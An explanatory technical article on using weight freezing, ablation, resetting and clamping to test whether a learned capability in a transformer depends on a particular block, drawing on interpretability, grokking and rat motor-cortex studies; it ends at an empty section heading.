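# Freezing individual network blocks to test whether a learned capability depends on them: logic, limits and interpretation

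## What freezing one block does, and what it can test

Freezing part of a neural network means holding that part's weights constant while training the rest. Engineers do it to reuse a trained network on a new task or to save computing time, but researchers can also use it to test whether a capability, such as adding three-digit numbers, depends on one part of the network. They freeze that part, continue training and see whether the capability still appears. The result is harder to interpret than it seems, because "the capability depends on this part" can mean at least four different things, and freezing directly tests only one.

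### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The intermediate results it computes between an input and its output are called activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next unless training changes them, but each new input produces new activations.

Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, a formula called the loss scores how wrong its outputs were, and a procedure called backpropagation works out the gradient: for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Each weight then moves a little in the opposite direction. With θ for all the weights together, g for the gradient, η for the learning rate (which sets the size of the step) and t for the step number, one update is

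θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some training step, usually with whatever else the training program needs to resume. A researcher can start two runs from the same checkpoint and let them differ in only one respect. In a freezing experiment, the researcher freezes part of the network in one run and nothing in the other, which is the control run.

Most of the recent experiments use transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first turns each token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which works on each position by itself. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer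 Circuits*, describe how the parts connect. All of them read from a common running total, the residual stream, and add their results to it. If x is the stream as it arrives at a layer, then, leaving out normalisation,

y = x + attention(x)

z = y + feedforward(y)

and z is what the next layer receives. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, and layer 4 can use something that layer 1 wrote even if layers 2 and 3 made no use of it. The attention part divides further, into heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own result to the stream independently of the others.

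Because the parts' outputs add together in this way, a researcher can treat pieces of different sizes as units. Here, a block is any part of the network whose weights can be frozen on their own. It can be a whole transformer layer, its attention part, its feed-forward part or a single head.

### The frozen update

Freezing a block changes the training step by one factor:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η (m ⊙ gₜ)

The mask m holds one number per weight, 0 for every weight in the frozen block and 1 for all the others, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. A frozen weight gets an update of zero and stays where it was. Every other weight gets the ordinary step. (Common optimisers add momentum and weight decay to this plain step, and with those the mask has to cover the whole update, since zeroing the gradient alone can let a weight drift.)

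A frozen block still computes its output. For example, a network with two weights might compute w₂ × w₁ × input. With an input of 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the output is 6. If the correct answer is 12 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for w₁ is the error times w₂ times the input, or −6 × 3 × 1 = −18. With w₂ frozen, one training step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises w₁ from 2 to 3.8, while w₂ stays at 3, so the output rises from 6 to 11.4.

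The frozen weight still took part in training. The error signal passed through it to reach the earlier weight, w₁, so the frozen weight's value entered that weight's gradient. The frozen weight's output also nearly doubled, because its input did.

Both points hold in real networks. *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for the widely used training library PyTorch, states that an operation's output needs a gradient if any of its inputs does, and that the library skips the backward computation only where no input needs one. So if a researcher freezes layer 3 of a four-layer transformer, layers 1 and 2 still learn from errors that come back through layer 3 and around it along the residual stream. If the researcher freezes the embedding and layers 1 to 3 together, the backward pass can stop at layer 4. This early stop saves computing time, whereas freezing a single middle layer saves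 little, so people who freeze for speed begin at the input end.

People more easily forget that the input to a frozen block can still change. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) contrasts transformers with convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition. In a convolutional network, one can cut the connections from trainable units into a frozen core, so that later training cannot change what the core computes on a given image. In a transformer, freezing a layer's weights leaves it connected to the shared residual stream, so its input can still change. A frozen attention head may attend to different tokens because earlier layers now write different things into the stream. Only the block's mapping from input to output stays fixed. In this respect, freezing is milder than ablation, which removes or overwrites a block's output. It is also looser than clamping, which holds chosen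 activations at set values. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) clamps attention patterns in this way during training.

Freezing comes from transfer learning, where engineers copy layers from a network trained on one task into a network for another, and often freeze them to avoid overfitting a small new dataset. Others froze layers to save computing time. Brock, Lim and colleagues (2017), in *FreezeOut*, cut training time by up to 20% on some image networks by reducing each layer's learning rate to zero in turn, though MosaicML's *Layer Freezing* reports no improvement in the trade-off between quality and speed. Researchers have used freezing as an experimental tool since at least 2014, when Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, used frozen copies of layers to measure how well a layer's features serve a task they were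 not trained for. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, later froze layers of language models to find out how many need to change.

### Four meanings of "depends on"

Take an invented example. A small transformer with four layers is learning arithmetic. At step 2,000 it can add two-digit numbers and fails on nearly all three-digit sums; in the control run it masters those at step 20,000. A researcher loads the checkpoint from step 2,000, freezes the whole of layer 3, and trains again on the same data in the same order. The researcher's hypothesis is that three-digit addition "depends on layer 3", which could mean any of the following:

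1. The finished model needs layer 3 in order to do the sums.
2. Layer 3 must change for the model to learn them.
3. Layer 3 is where ordinary training puts the change.
4. No other block could take layer 3's place, so that no set of changes elsewhere in the network would produce the capability.

Testing whether the finished model needs layer 3 means removing that layer's output from the control model at step 20,000 and measuring accuracy on addition problems. If accuracy falls from 98% to 5%, the model needs the layer. The frozen run may still have learned three-digit addition on schedule. By step 2,000, layer 3 might already have learned to bring together digits in the same column, which addition requires at any length, and so needed no further training.

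Something close to this happens whenever people adapt a pretrained language model. Lee and colleagues took BERT, a model with 12 layers, froze the embedding and the first nine layers, and trained the rest on a set of language tasks. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 84.2% when everything was trainable. On a test of grammatical acceptability, the loss was much larger, from 58.3 to 47.5 on that test's own scale. The frozen layers still processed every sentence, but training them further added little on the first test because pretraining had already put most of what the task required into them.

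Conversely, a layer that a finished model uses is not necessarily the layer that has to change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found a similar result for stored facts. Causal tracing, a method for finding where a finished model carries a fact as it processes a sentence, did not indicate which layer to edit to change the fact. An edit to one layer can override information in another.

Freezing layer 3 tests whether that layer must change for the model to learn three-digit addition, since the mask keeps layer 3 from changing and leaves everything else in place. The frozen run may learn the skill at about step 20,000, as the control did (no effect), learn it later, say at step 31,000 (a delay), or finish training without learning it (absence). Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, saw all three outcomes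 in a four-layer transformer of about two million weights that had to work out the rules of a puzzle from examples. They froze either one layer or the embedding partway through training and let the rest keep training. For one of the skills they tracked, freezing the embedding caused no noticeable delay, while freezing a transformer layer early did. For another skill, freezing a transformer layer early often led to long delays, or to runs that still lacked the skill when training stopped at 1,000 epochs (passes through the data).

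The experiment tests only whether layer 3 must change after step 2,000, given the state it had reached by then, this data, this learning rate and this number of steps. These conditions are easy to leave out when reporting the result. Freezing the same layer at step 0 would fix it at its random starting values, which is a different and usually harsher test. The result also depends on how "learn" is defined. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight algorithmic tasks, including three-digit addition, and counted a task as acquired at the first step where accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three consecutive checkpoints. Before that point, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could often extract the correct output token. A freezing experiment that uses a definition like Billa's therefore measures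 when the behaviour appears, though the network may contain relevant information well before then.

Comparing the control run's checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 20,000 shows where ordinary training changes the network. Layer 3's weights, for example, might have moved further than those of any other layer. The frozen run cannot show this, because it prevents layer 3 from changing, but it can show that the change was optional. With layer 3 frozen, layer 4 might learn to carry digits instead, and the capability might arrive on time. A large change in a block is therefore no proof that the change was necessary. If the capability does require layer 3 to change, the control run must have changed it at least a little, because a control run that left layer 3 alone would be the same as the frozen run. The required change could still be a small movement in the right weights.

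*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) separates these questions. In models that reason about images, reinforcement learning (training by reward) concentrated its changes in the middle and late layers, and merged models that kept those layers also kept the improvements. The paper notes that this does not show whether those layers had to change during training for the gains to arise, so it tests this by freezing layers. The gains disappeared when the late layers were frozen.

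In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) adapted a 22-layer French language model to biomedical text. Such a model normally trains by filling in masked words using the text on both sides. A temporary detour into predicting the next word, followed by a short return to masked words, raised its average score on eight biomedical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. The detour mostly changed the lower layers. In layers 0 to 7, models with and without the detour differed by 5 to 44 times as much as two no-detour models that differed only in their random seed, while in higher layers the ratio was close to 1. Consistent with this, freezing layers 0 to 7 during the detour lowered the score to 59.3, which the researchers could not distinguish statistically from the score without a detour. Freezing layers 8 to 14 instead lowered it only to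 61.2.

Touchent and de la Clergerie then copied the finished layers 0 to 7 from the detour model into the no-detour model, but this transferred none of the benefit. On the task with the widest gap, where the two models scored 39.9 and 32.8, the hybrid scored 31.9. Copying layers 8 to 14, which could stay frozen during the detour with little loss of benefit, recovered 35% of the gap. So the low layers had to change during training, but copying them alone afterwards did not transfer the benefit. They suggest that the copied layers no longer matched the layers above, which had adapted to different lower layers. The transplant figures come from one task and three seeds, and the freezing results come from one model of about 150 million weights, frozen in groups of seven or eight layers, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern.

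The strongest of the four claims is that no other block could take layer 3's place. A single frozen run that learns three-digit addition refutes it, because the other blocks have then produced the capability with no change in layer 3. A frozen run that fails supports the claim only weakly, because training can miss a solution that exists. Yosinski and colleagues showed this with an eight-layer image network trained to sort pictures into 500 categories. They froze its first few layers in their trained state, reset the layers above to random values and trained those again on the same task. A good setting for the upper layers existed, since they had it before the reset. With one or two layers frozen, retraining recovered the original accuracy of 62.5%. With three to six frozen, it fell short, most of all at four and five. The shortfall disappeared when the lower layers could change as well.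 Yosinski and colleagues attributed it to features in neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other during the original training, in a way that the upper layers could not relearn alone.

If the addition model never learns its sums in the frozen run, the other three layers may have no setting that can add, or such a setting may exist and training may have failed to find it. If longer runs and runs with other random seeds and learning rates also fail, the first explanation becomes more plausible, but these runs sample only a few of the paths that training could take. Sometimes an argument from the architecture can settle the matter. For instance, Elhage and colleagues note that a transformer with no layers cannot move information between tokens, so it can predict the next token only from the current one. Such a model cannot learn addition however long it trains. Freezing rarely allows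 so clear an argument, because a frozen attention part still moves information.

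## Choosing between freezing, removing, resetting and holding activity fixed

Freezing layer 3 of the addition model shows whether that layer has to change for the model to learn addition. Other interventions are needed to show whether the finished model uses layer 3, or how much of the skill would survive if the layer lost what it had learned. The results of these interventions are easy to confuse.

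| Intervention | Procedure | Question it answers | Commonest wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Keep the block's weights constant and train the rest | Must this block change, from this checkpoint on, for the capability to appear? | "The capability arrived on time, so the model does not use the block." |
| Ablation | Remove or overwrite the block's output, usually in a finished model and without further training | Does the finished model need the block's normal output? | "Accuracy held up, so the block does nothing", or "accuracy collapsed, so the capability is in the block" |
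| Resetting | Return the trained block's weights to random values, then train again | How much of the capability survives in the other blocks, and how fast can training rebuild the rest? | "The capability came back, so the block did not matter." |
| Clamping | Hold chosen activations at set values, during training or in a finished model | Does the capability need these activations to vary? | "The capability failed, so the block has to learn." |

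Freezing and clamping have different effects. In the two-weight network described earlier, the output still rose from 6 to 11.4 with w₂ frozen. Clamping the output at 6 would have kept it there whatever the value of w₁, and w₁ would have received no gradient through it.

Papers also use "freezing" and "frozen" for other procedures. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses "freezing" for holding attention heads' outputs at the values they had in the undisturbed model, which is clamping in a finished network that gets no further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses "frozen probe" for a small classifier that is trained once on a model's activations and then reused without retraining. Neither procedure fixes a block's weights while the rest of the network learns, so readers of a "freezing" result should first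 check whether any training happened.

### Removing a block from a finished model

Ablation takes the least compute of the four interventions because it needs no training. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, used it on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They removed each layer separately by setting all its attention and feed-forward weights to zero, so that it added nothing to the residual stream, and measured accuracy on two collections of mathematics problems. Most removals had little effect, but removing layer 23 of Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 of Llama, cut accuracy by 60 to 80%. On a test of factual recall, even the most damaging removals reduced accuracy by only 10 to 30%.

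They then repeated the test on three further versions of each model: one trained to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The same layers were critical every time. Layer 23 could be equally important before and after reinforcement learning even if that training had changed it, so the result does not show that the later training left the critical layers alone. To find out whether the gains require a change in layer 23, one would have to freeze it during reinforcement learning.

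Removing a layer can also lower accuracy simply because the model can no longer produce coherent text, and a model in that state fails any test. This happened when Nepal and colleagues removed layer 1 of Qwen or either of the first two layers of Llama. When they removed layer 23 of Qwen, the model still wrote fluently but failed at mathematics, which makes it more plausible that this layer has a specific role in mathematics.

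Two removals can lower a score by similar amounts for different reasons. Biloš and colleagues studied models that take a table in which only some rows have labels and predict the missing ones. One of these models, TabPFNv2, has 12 blocks, numbered 0 to 11. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a row's label from the activations after block 9. Its accuracy averaged 0.780 over 49 datasets. They then removed the feed-forward part of a single block and applied the same probe again. Accuracy fell to 0.404 without the feed-forward part of block 0, and to 0.451 without that of block 9.

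These figures don't distinguish the two blocks, but new probes trained on the damaged activations do. On 11 datasets where the intact model scored 0.907, a new probe lost only 6.3 percentage points without block 9's feed-forward part, compared with 48.1 without block 0's. Removing block 9's part had therefore left most of the label information in place, but in a form that the old probe could not decode.

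Biloš and colleagues conclude that block 0 sets up a coordinate frame that the later blocks rely on, and that block 9 puts the information into the form that the model's readout uses. The evidence for block 9 is good. They also argue that class information survives in a different frame after block 0 is removed, because a new probe still beats chance, but after a loss of 48 points, little of that information was still linearly decodable.

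The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the block's output. Zero is the simplest choice, though later layers may never have received anything like it in training. Mean ablation substitutes the block's average output over many inputs, which keeps the constant part of its contribution and removes only what depends on the input. Researchers can also substitute the block's output on a different input, which is a realistic value but carries the wrong information. A block may seem necessary with one replacement but not with another, so researchers should report which one they used.

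An ablation result is also specific to the trained model. Biloš and colleagues replaced the first block of Mitra, another table model, with a pass-through, which lowered the score by 15.8 points in version 1 and 41.1 in version 1.1. They attribute the gap to differences in how the versions were trained.

### When other heads make up for the missing one

An ablation that does no harm is harder to interpret than one that does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happens without any further training. The other layer computes something different on the same input because what it reads from the residual stream has changed. The effect surprised them partly because the models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and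 so encourages redundancy.

Researchers now call this self-repair, and its best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, are largely responsible for writing that name to the output. Gong and colleagues found that the model scored the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one when intact, and 2.29 higher after they removed all three name movers.

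The margin barely moved because eight other heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Testing heads one at a time would therefore underrate both groups, because the backups cover the loss of the name movers and do little until the name movers are gone.

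Gong and colleagues prove that this blind spot is unavoidable for a whole class of methods. They construct a case in which a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head have the same activations, the same gradients and the same (zero) effect when removed from the intact model. No score built from those quantities can tell them apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore removes the known heads first. For every other head u it computes

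growth(u) = effect of removing u once the known heads are gone − effect of removing u from the intact model

where "effect" measures how far the model's next-token predictions shift. An irrelevant head scores near zero, because its removal never matters. A head that always matters also scores low if it matters equally in both conditions, since the two effects cancel. A backup scores high.

On the GPT-2 task, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check that the method was not just detecting heads that react to any disturbance, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did similar damage at similar depth. Removing these sets instead lowered the result to about 40%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

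With the name movers removed, they "froze" the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that the heads kept their usual contribution but could not increase it. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen. Ablating the backups would have been a less clean test of whether they compensate, because it would also have removed whatever they contributed before the damage. The method did less well beyond this well-studied example. In twelve tests across four kinds of circuit, its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

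Some of the response to a removal comes from normalisation. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each part uses it, so removing a large contribution can make the remaining ones larger after rescaling. When Gong and colleagues held the rescaling factors at their values from the intact network, the 94.1% rose to 98.3%, because heads that had only seemed to gain importance dropped down the ranking.

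Layers also adjust to one another when nothing is missing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, the average for neighbours was about −0.2, so on average each layer partly undid what the previous one added. The correction grew and shrank with the strength of the previous layer's output. If layer 5 adds 10 units in some direction and layer 6 removes 2 in response, removing layer 5 lowers the total by only 8, because layer 6 no longer has anything to correct. The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of layer 5 and layer 6's response to it.

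This complicates comparisons between checkpoints. In the language model OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction 5% of the way through training, but it had begun to appear by 21% and kept strengthening. If removing a layer does less harm late in training than early, part of the reason may be that the next layer corrects more for the removal. GPT-2 showed no such correction, so this mechanism cannot explain the backup name movers.

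A frozen block still contributes to the residual stream, so freezing does not trigger self-repair in this way. However, freezing gives the other blocks thousands of training steps to learn a substitute, while ablating a block in a finished model gives them none.

### Resetting a block and watching it recover

Resetting a block erases what it has learned but lets it learn again, which is close to the opposite of freezing, where the block keeps what it has learned but can learn nothing more. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, turned to resetting because ablation gave them too little information. Removing any of the groups of weights they were studying destroyed both of the abilities they wanted to compare.

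Their main model was an eight-layer transformer with 25 million weights, trained on 196,000 random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. This was about one and a half times as much data as it could memorise. Nothing in a random sequence helps predict the next token, so the model could only recall it. Each token carries 11 bits of information, since 2¹¹ = 2,048, so the researchers could measure the model's memory in bits. It held 3.6 bits per weight, which matches an earlier estimate of the most such a model can hold.

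The same model had learned breadth-first search, which explores a network of points level by level from a starting point. Each problem had 32 points, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The model scored 93.25% on problems it had not seen.

Peng and colleagues grouped the weights by function across all eight layers. Query and key weights determine which tokens an attention head draws on. Value and output weights determine what the head copies from those tokens and how it writes the result to the stream. Each of these groups has 4.2 million weights, and the feed-forward parts have 15.7 million. Because a "block" in this study is one kind of component across every layer, the results do not show which layer matters.

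They began with freezing. Starting from the trained model, they froze everything except one group and taught the model something new: either depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before turning back, or a fresh set of random sequences. They also measured how much of the old memory survived the lessons in depth-first search. The resets came afterwards. The results for memory and search were as follows:

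| Group of weights | Depth-first search accuracy, training only this group | New memory, in bits per trained weight | Old memory kept after learning depth-first search | The same, with 1% of the old sequences mixed in | Unreplayed memory recovered after a reset (lightest load) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | about 91.2% | 1.54 | 54% | 80.14% | 42.45% |
| Value-output | about 91.2% | 2.30 | 19% | 75.52% | 35.39% |
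| Feed-forward | 90.5% | 2.80 | 28% | 56.34% | 0.00% |

Peng and colleagues found that any one group of weights could learn depth-first search to about 90% accuracy with all the others frozen, so no single group had to change. Their model could already do breadth-first search, and the result might not hold for a model trained from scratch. The groups also differed in how well they learned. When only as many feed-forward weights were trained as there are query-key weights, accuracy reached only about 86%. The feed-forward weights did best at memorising new sequences.

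The researchers used resets to test where the model stored abilities it had already learned. For breadth-first search, they reset one group, or both attention groups together, to random values and then retrained the entire model on search problems. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in every case, so they compared the groups by recovery speed instead. The model recovered fastest after a feed-forward reset, followed by a value-output reset, a query-key reset, and finally a reset of both attention groups.

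Most of the search procedure probably survived the feed-forward reset in the attention weights, which would explain this order. The amount of damage cannot explain it, because the feed-forward reset wiped out almost four times as many weights as the query-key reset. Nor can it be explained by feed-forward weights being better at learning search, since they learned depth-first search more slowly than the attention weights did. The eventual recovery does not show that the query-key weights were unimportant, because retraining had to rebuild what they did and had the data to do so.

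Memorised sequences need a different test, because a model that sees them again can memorise them again. Peng and colleagues trained a separate model on random sequences alone, reset one group, and retrained the whole model on only 10% of the sequences. They then tested it on the other 90%. Because the model could not work out these sequences from the 10%, any that it recalled must have survived in weights outside the reset group.

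The lightest load was 75% of what the query-key weights could hold by themselves, so in principle the memories could have been in any group of weights. None of the untouched 90% of the memories came back after a feed-forward reset, compared with 42.45% after a query-key reset and 35.39% after a value-output reset.

The proposed explanation is that the feed-forward weights store the sequences and the attention weights provide access to them. Training on a tenth of the sequences can therefore restore access to the others too, but it cannot bring back stored tokens that the reset erased.

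A recovery of 0.00% alone does not prove storage. The feed-forward weights might also help access the stored sequences, and resetting 15.7 million weights may do more damage than 10% of the data can repair. Results at heavier loads partly address these concerns. As the load grew, recovery after the two attention resets fell from around 40% to about 1.8%, presumably because access to a larger memory is harder to restore. Recovery after a feed-forward reset stayed near zero while the feed-forward weights had room for everything, then rose to 0.08% and 0.26% once the load exceeded their capacity, as one would expect if some sequences were stored in the attention weights. This rise fits the storage account, but it is too small to be strong evidence.

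The experiment with mixed-in sequences supports the distinction better. When the model learned depth-first search through its value-output weights alone, it lost about four-fifths of its old memory. When the training data included just 1% of the old sequences, it kept 75.52%, compared with 56.34% when it learned through the feed-forward weights. So few sequences could hardly have restored erased memories, but they could have kept a route to them open. The large loss therefore does not establish that the memories were stored in the value-output weights.

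Peng and colleagues also trained one group of weights at a time in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with about half a billion weights. Query-key training reached 29.4% on predicting the output of short programs, and feed-forward training reached 21.1%. The order reversed for memorising 15,000 facts, with 92.2% for the feed-forward weights and 1.0% for the query-key weights. Unlike in the small model, learning to predict program outputs through the feed-forward weights destroyed more old factual knowledge than learning through the value-output weights. The researchers suggest that realistic tasks keep drawing on stored facts and so help the model retain them. They ran no resets on Qwen, so the direct evidence for storage and access comes from the model with 25 million weights.

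### Learning a skill and performing it

A part of a system can be necessary for learning a skill but not for performing it. *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015) reports such a case in rats. The rats earned a reward by pressing a lever twice with a set delay, typically 700 milliseconds, between presses. Over weeks of practice, each rat developed its own fixed sequence of movements to fill the gap. When the researchers destroyed the motor cortex, the sequences were unchanged on the first day of renewed training. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned the skill.

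Ölveczky (2015), the study's senior author, reports in the lecture slides *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution* that only one of 11 trained rats showed a significant effect of the damage, and that the comparison of learning involved 15 intact rats and 11 without a motor cortex. Kawai and colleagues propose that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper circuits, which can then produce the movements without it.

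In a later experiment, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022, *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*) silenced only the motor cortex neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in learned movement. They estimate that they reached about half of these neurons. Every control rat mastered the task within 30,000 trials. The rats with silenced neurons did not, and those that continued past 60,000 trials still failed. Silencing the same pathway after learning had no effect, but silencing the striatum's input from the thalamus did disrupt the learned skill.

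Both studies removed or silenced tissue, which is closer to ablation than to freezing, because motor cortex that is missing from the start contributes nothing during learning, while a frozen block keeps computing. The same logic still applies to freezing. Suppose layer 2 of the addition model learns to mark which column each digit belongs to, and layer 3 uses those marks to learn carrying. Later in training, layer 1 also learns to mark the columns. Removing layer 2 at step 20,000 would then do little harm, even though freezing it at step 2,000 might have delayed or prevented the skill. The two tests can also disagree in the opposite way, as described earlier. A block that has learned its part before the freeze can stay frozen without harm, but removing it destroys the skill.

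Freezing and ablation can disagree even if neither experiment is faulty. But before concluding that the finished model can do without a block, a researcher needs to rule out self-repair, for instance by removing the block together with its likely backups.

Other neuroscientists have disputed how far the finding in rats extends. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that animals needed the cortex to perform a learned reach for a food pellet. It attributes the different result either to the task, since reaching requires precise aim while the lever task mainly requires timing, or to the method, since the reaching study used light to switch the cortex off within moments.

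The method can matter because suddenly removing a brain area can make it look more important than it is. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, injected a silencing drug into the motor cortex of rats that had mastered the lever task, which severely disrupted the skill. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later it performed as well as before. In zebra finches, they could trace the cause. Damage to one song area deprived another of its usual input, and the song deteriorated within hours. By the second day, the deprived area had readjusted and the song had recovered.

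Ablation in a transformer is always sudden in this sense. Later layers receive input unlike anything in their training and can't adjust to it without retraining. This is how removing part of block 9 in the table model could ruin a probe's score while leaving most of the information intact. Retraining after the removal lets the later layers adjust, but it may also reteach the skill. The memory test used by Peng and colleagues avoids this problem because the model never saw the tested sequences again.

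Whether a trained system needs a part can also depend on what else the system has learned. Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, trained rats to press three levers in order. Rats that had practised a single sequence until it was automatic could still perform it without a motor cortex, but rats that followed changing light signals could not perform theirs. When rats practised one automatic sequence alongside the signalled ones, the automatic sequence came to depend on the motor cortex too. Similarly, a network trained only on addition may be able to do without a layer that is essential for the same sums in a network that has also learned other tasks with the same digits.

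## Running a freezing experiment and measuring the delay

A freezing experiment usually comes down to one number, the delay: the acquisition time in the frozen run minus the acquisition time in the control run. The acquisition time is the first training step at which the capability passes a stated score and then stays above it for a stated period. To get a delay worth interpreting, a researcher has to:

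1. write down a prediction;
2. choose the block;
3. choose when to freeze it, and whether to unfreeze it later;
4. start the frozen run and the control run from the same checkpoint;
5. fix the score threshold, the period for which the score must hold, and the training budget;
6. evaluate often enough to see the delay;
7. keep measuring other capabilities too.

These choices belong in a plan written before the frozen runs start, because afterwards it is easy to pick the threshold or freeze time that gives the most interesting result. Saha and colleagues took most of these steps in their study of a small transformer learning a puzzle, but two of their choices limit what the results can support.

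### The Alchemy task and its three stages

Alchemy is a game in which potions change the properties of stones. Saha and colleagues turned it into a prediction problem for their four-layer transformer. Each puzzle, called a chemistry, has eight stones at the corners of an imaginary cube. A potion turns a stone into the one at the other end of an edge, and the potions come in three pairs with opposite effects. The model receives examples from one chemistry (this stone plus this potion gave that stone) and must predict the result of a new case, choosing among 108 possible stones. The researchers kept a tenth of the 1,571 chemistries out of training to test the model.

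In the withheld potion pair version of the task, the examples leave out one pair of potions, and the question is about one of those two. Without that pair, the cube splits into two halves of four stones, with no example connecting them. The answer is always in the half that does not contain the starting stone.

An unfrozen model learns this in three stages. By about epoch 100, it answers only with stones from the current chemistry. Between epochs 100 and 240, it learns to pick the right stone whenever it picks the correct half, but it still picks the correct half only at chance level. Between about 220 and 320, it learns which half is correct.

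The model can choose the right stone within a half before it can choose the correct half because it can use the stones' rewards to guess which ones are neighbours of the starting stone. A potion can change the reward by only one step. Only one of the starting stone's three neighbours is in the correct half, so a model that can identify the neighbours gets the stone right whenever it gets the half right. For a while, this even makes the model choose the wrong half more often, because the other two neighbours are there.

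Overall accuracy is the product of the three skills:

accuracy = (share of answers from the current chemistry) × (share of those in the correct half) × (share of those that are the right stone)

Overall accuracy is 1 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%, after the first stage, about 50% after the second, and about 100% after the third. A researcher who timed only when overall accuracy reached 95% would detect the third stage but miss the second, so Saha and colleagues timed each skill separately.

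### Deciding what to freeze, and when

A usable prediction specifies the block, the capability, the time of the freeze and the smallest delay that would support it. For the addition model, the prediction might be that freezing layer 3 at step 2,000 will delay three-digit addition by at least 3,000 steps in most seeds without harming two-digit addition. A delay of 500 steps would then count against the prediction.

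Without a written prediction, it is easy to find a seemingly meaningful result in a large sweep. Five blocks, 20 freeze times and two later stages give 200 average delays, and some will look striking by chance. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (2026), a study of grokking, shows how to handle a failed prediction. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new examples only much later, often suddenly. The preregistered prediction was that larger models would succeed less often in one condition. Instead, 2, 3 and 2 runs out of 12 succeeded at 12,000, 1 million and 50 million weights, and the paper reports the prediction as missed.

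The choice of block determines how specific the conclusion can be. Saha and colleagues froze each of the four layers in turn, and also the embedding. From the dimensions they give, one layer holds about half a million weights, a quarter of the model. Their results can therefore show that a layer has to keep changing, but not whether its attention or feed-forward part is responsible. The embedding is much smaller than a layer because it covers only a small vocabulary of stone features and potions, so a fair comparison would need blocks of more similar size.

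The freeze has to come before the control run acquires the capability, because the two runs are identical until the freeze. If the control run reaches and holds 95% at epoch 300, a freeze at epoch 310 must give a delay of zero, whatever the block does. This means training the control run first and placing the freezes before its acquisition time. Saha and colleagues tried freeze times 10 epochs apart. They counted these times from the epoch at which the control run completed the first stage, since runs with different seeds reach that point at different times.

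Each block stayed frozen for the rest of the run. A permanent freeze tests whether the block must change at any time afterwards, so a series of freezes starting at different times can show when the block no longer needs to change, but not when it first needs to. If freezing a layer at epoch 100 prevents a skill, the necessary change might otherwise have come at epoch 110 or only at epoch 200. A temporary freeze, lifted after a set number of steps, tests one stretch of training.

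Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found that early interventions can have inconsistent effects on when a network generalises. They trained small networks that grok, for example on deciding whether two numbers are both odd or both even. Instead of freezing blocks, they briefly raised or lowered the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, then restored it and measured how much sooner or later the network generalised. In one run they tried this at 331 starting points with ten strengths each. Before about epoch 5,000, neither the direction nor the strength of the change had a stable relationship with the timing. From about epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, stronger decay reliably brought generalisation forward and weaker decay delayed it, although accuracy on new examples was still at chance.

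Freezing may behave differently, but it also disturbs a run, and an early disturbance may speed up or delay acquisition for reasons that have little to do with the block. One large delay after one early freeze is therefore weak evidence. Similar delays after freezes at several neighbouring times are better evidence, and a sweep like that of Saha and colleagues provides them.

### Starting both runs from the same state

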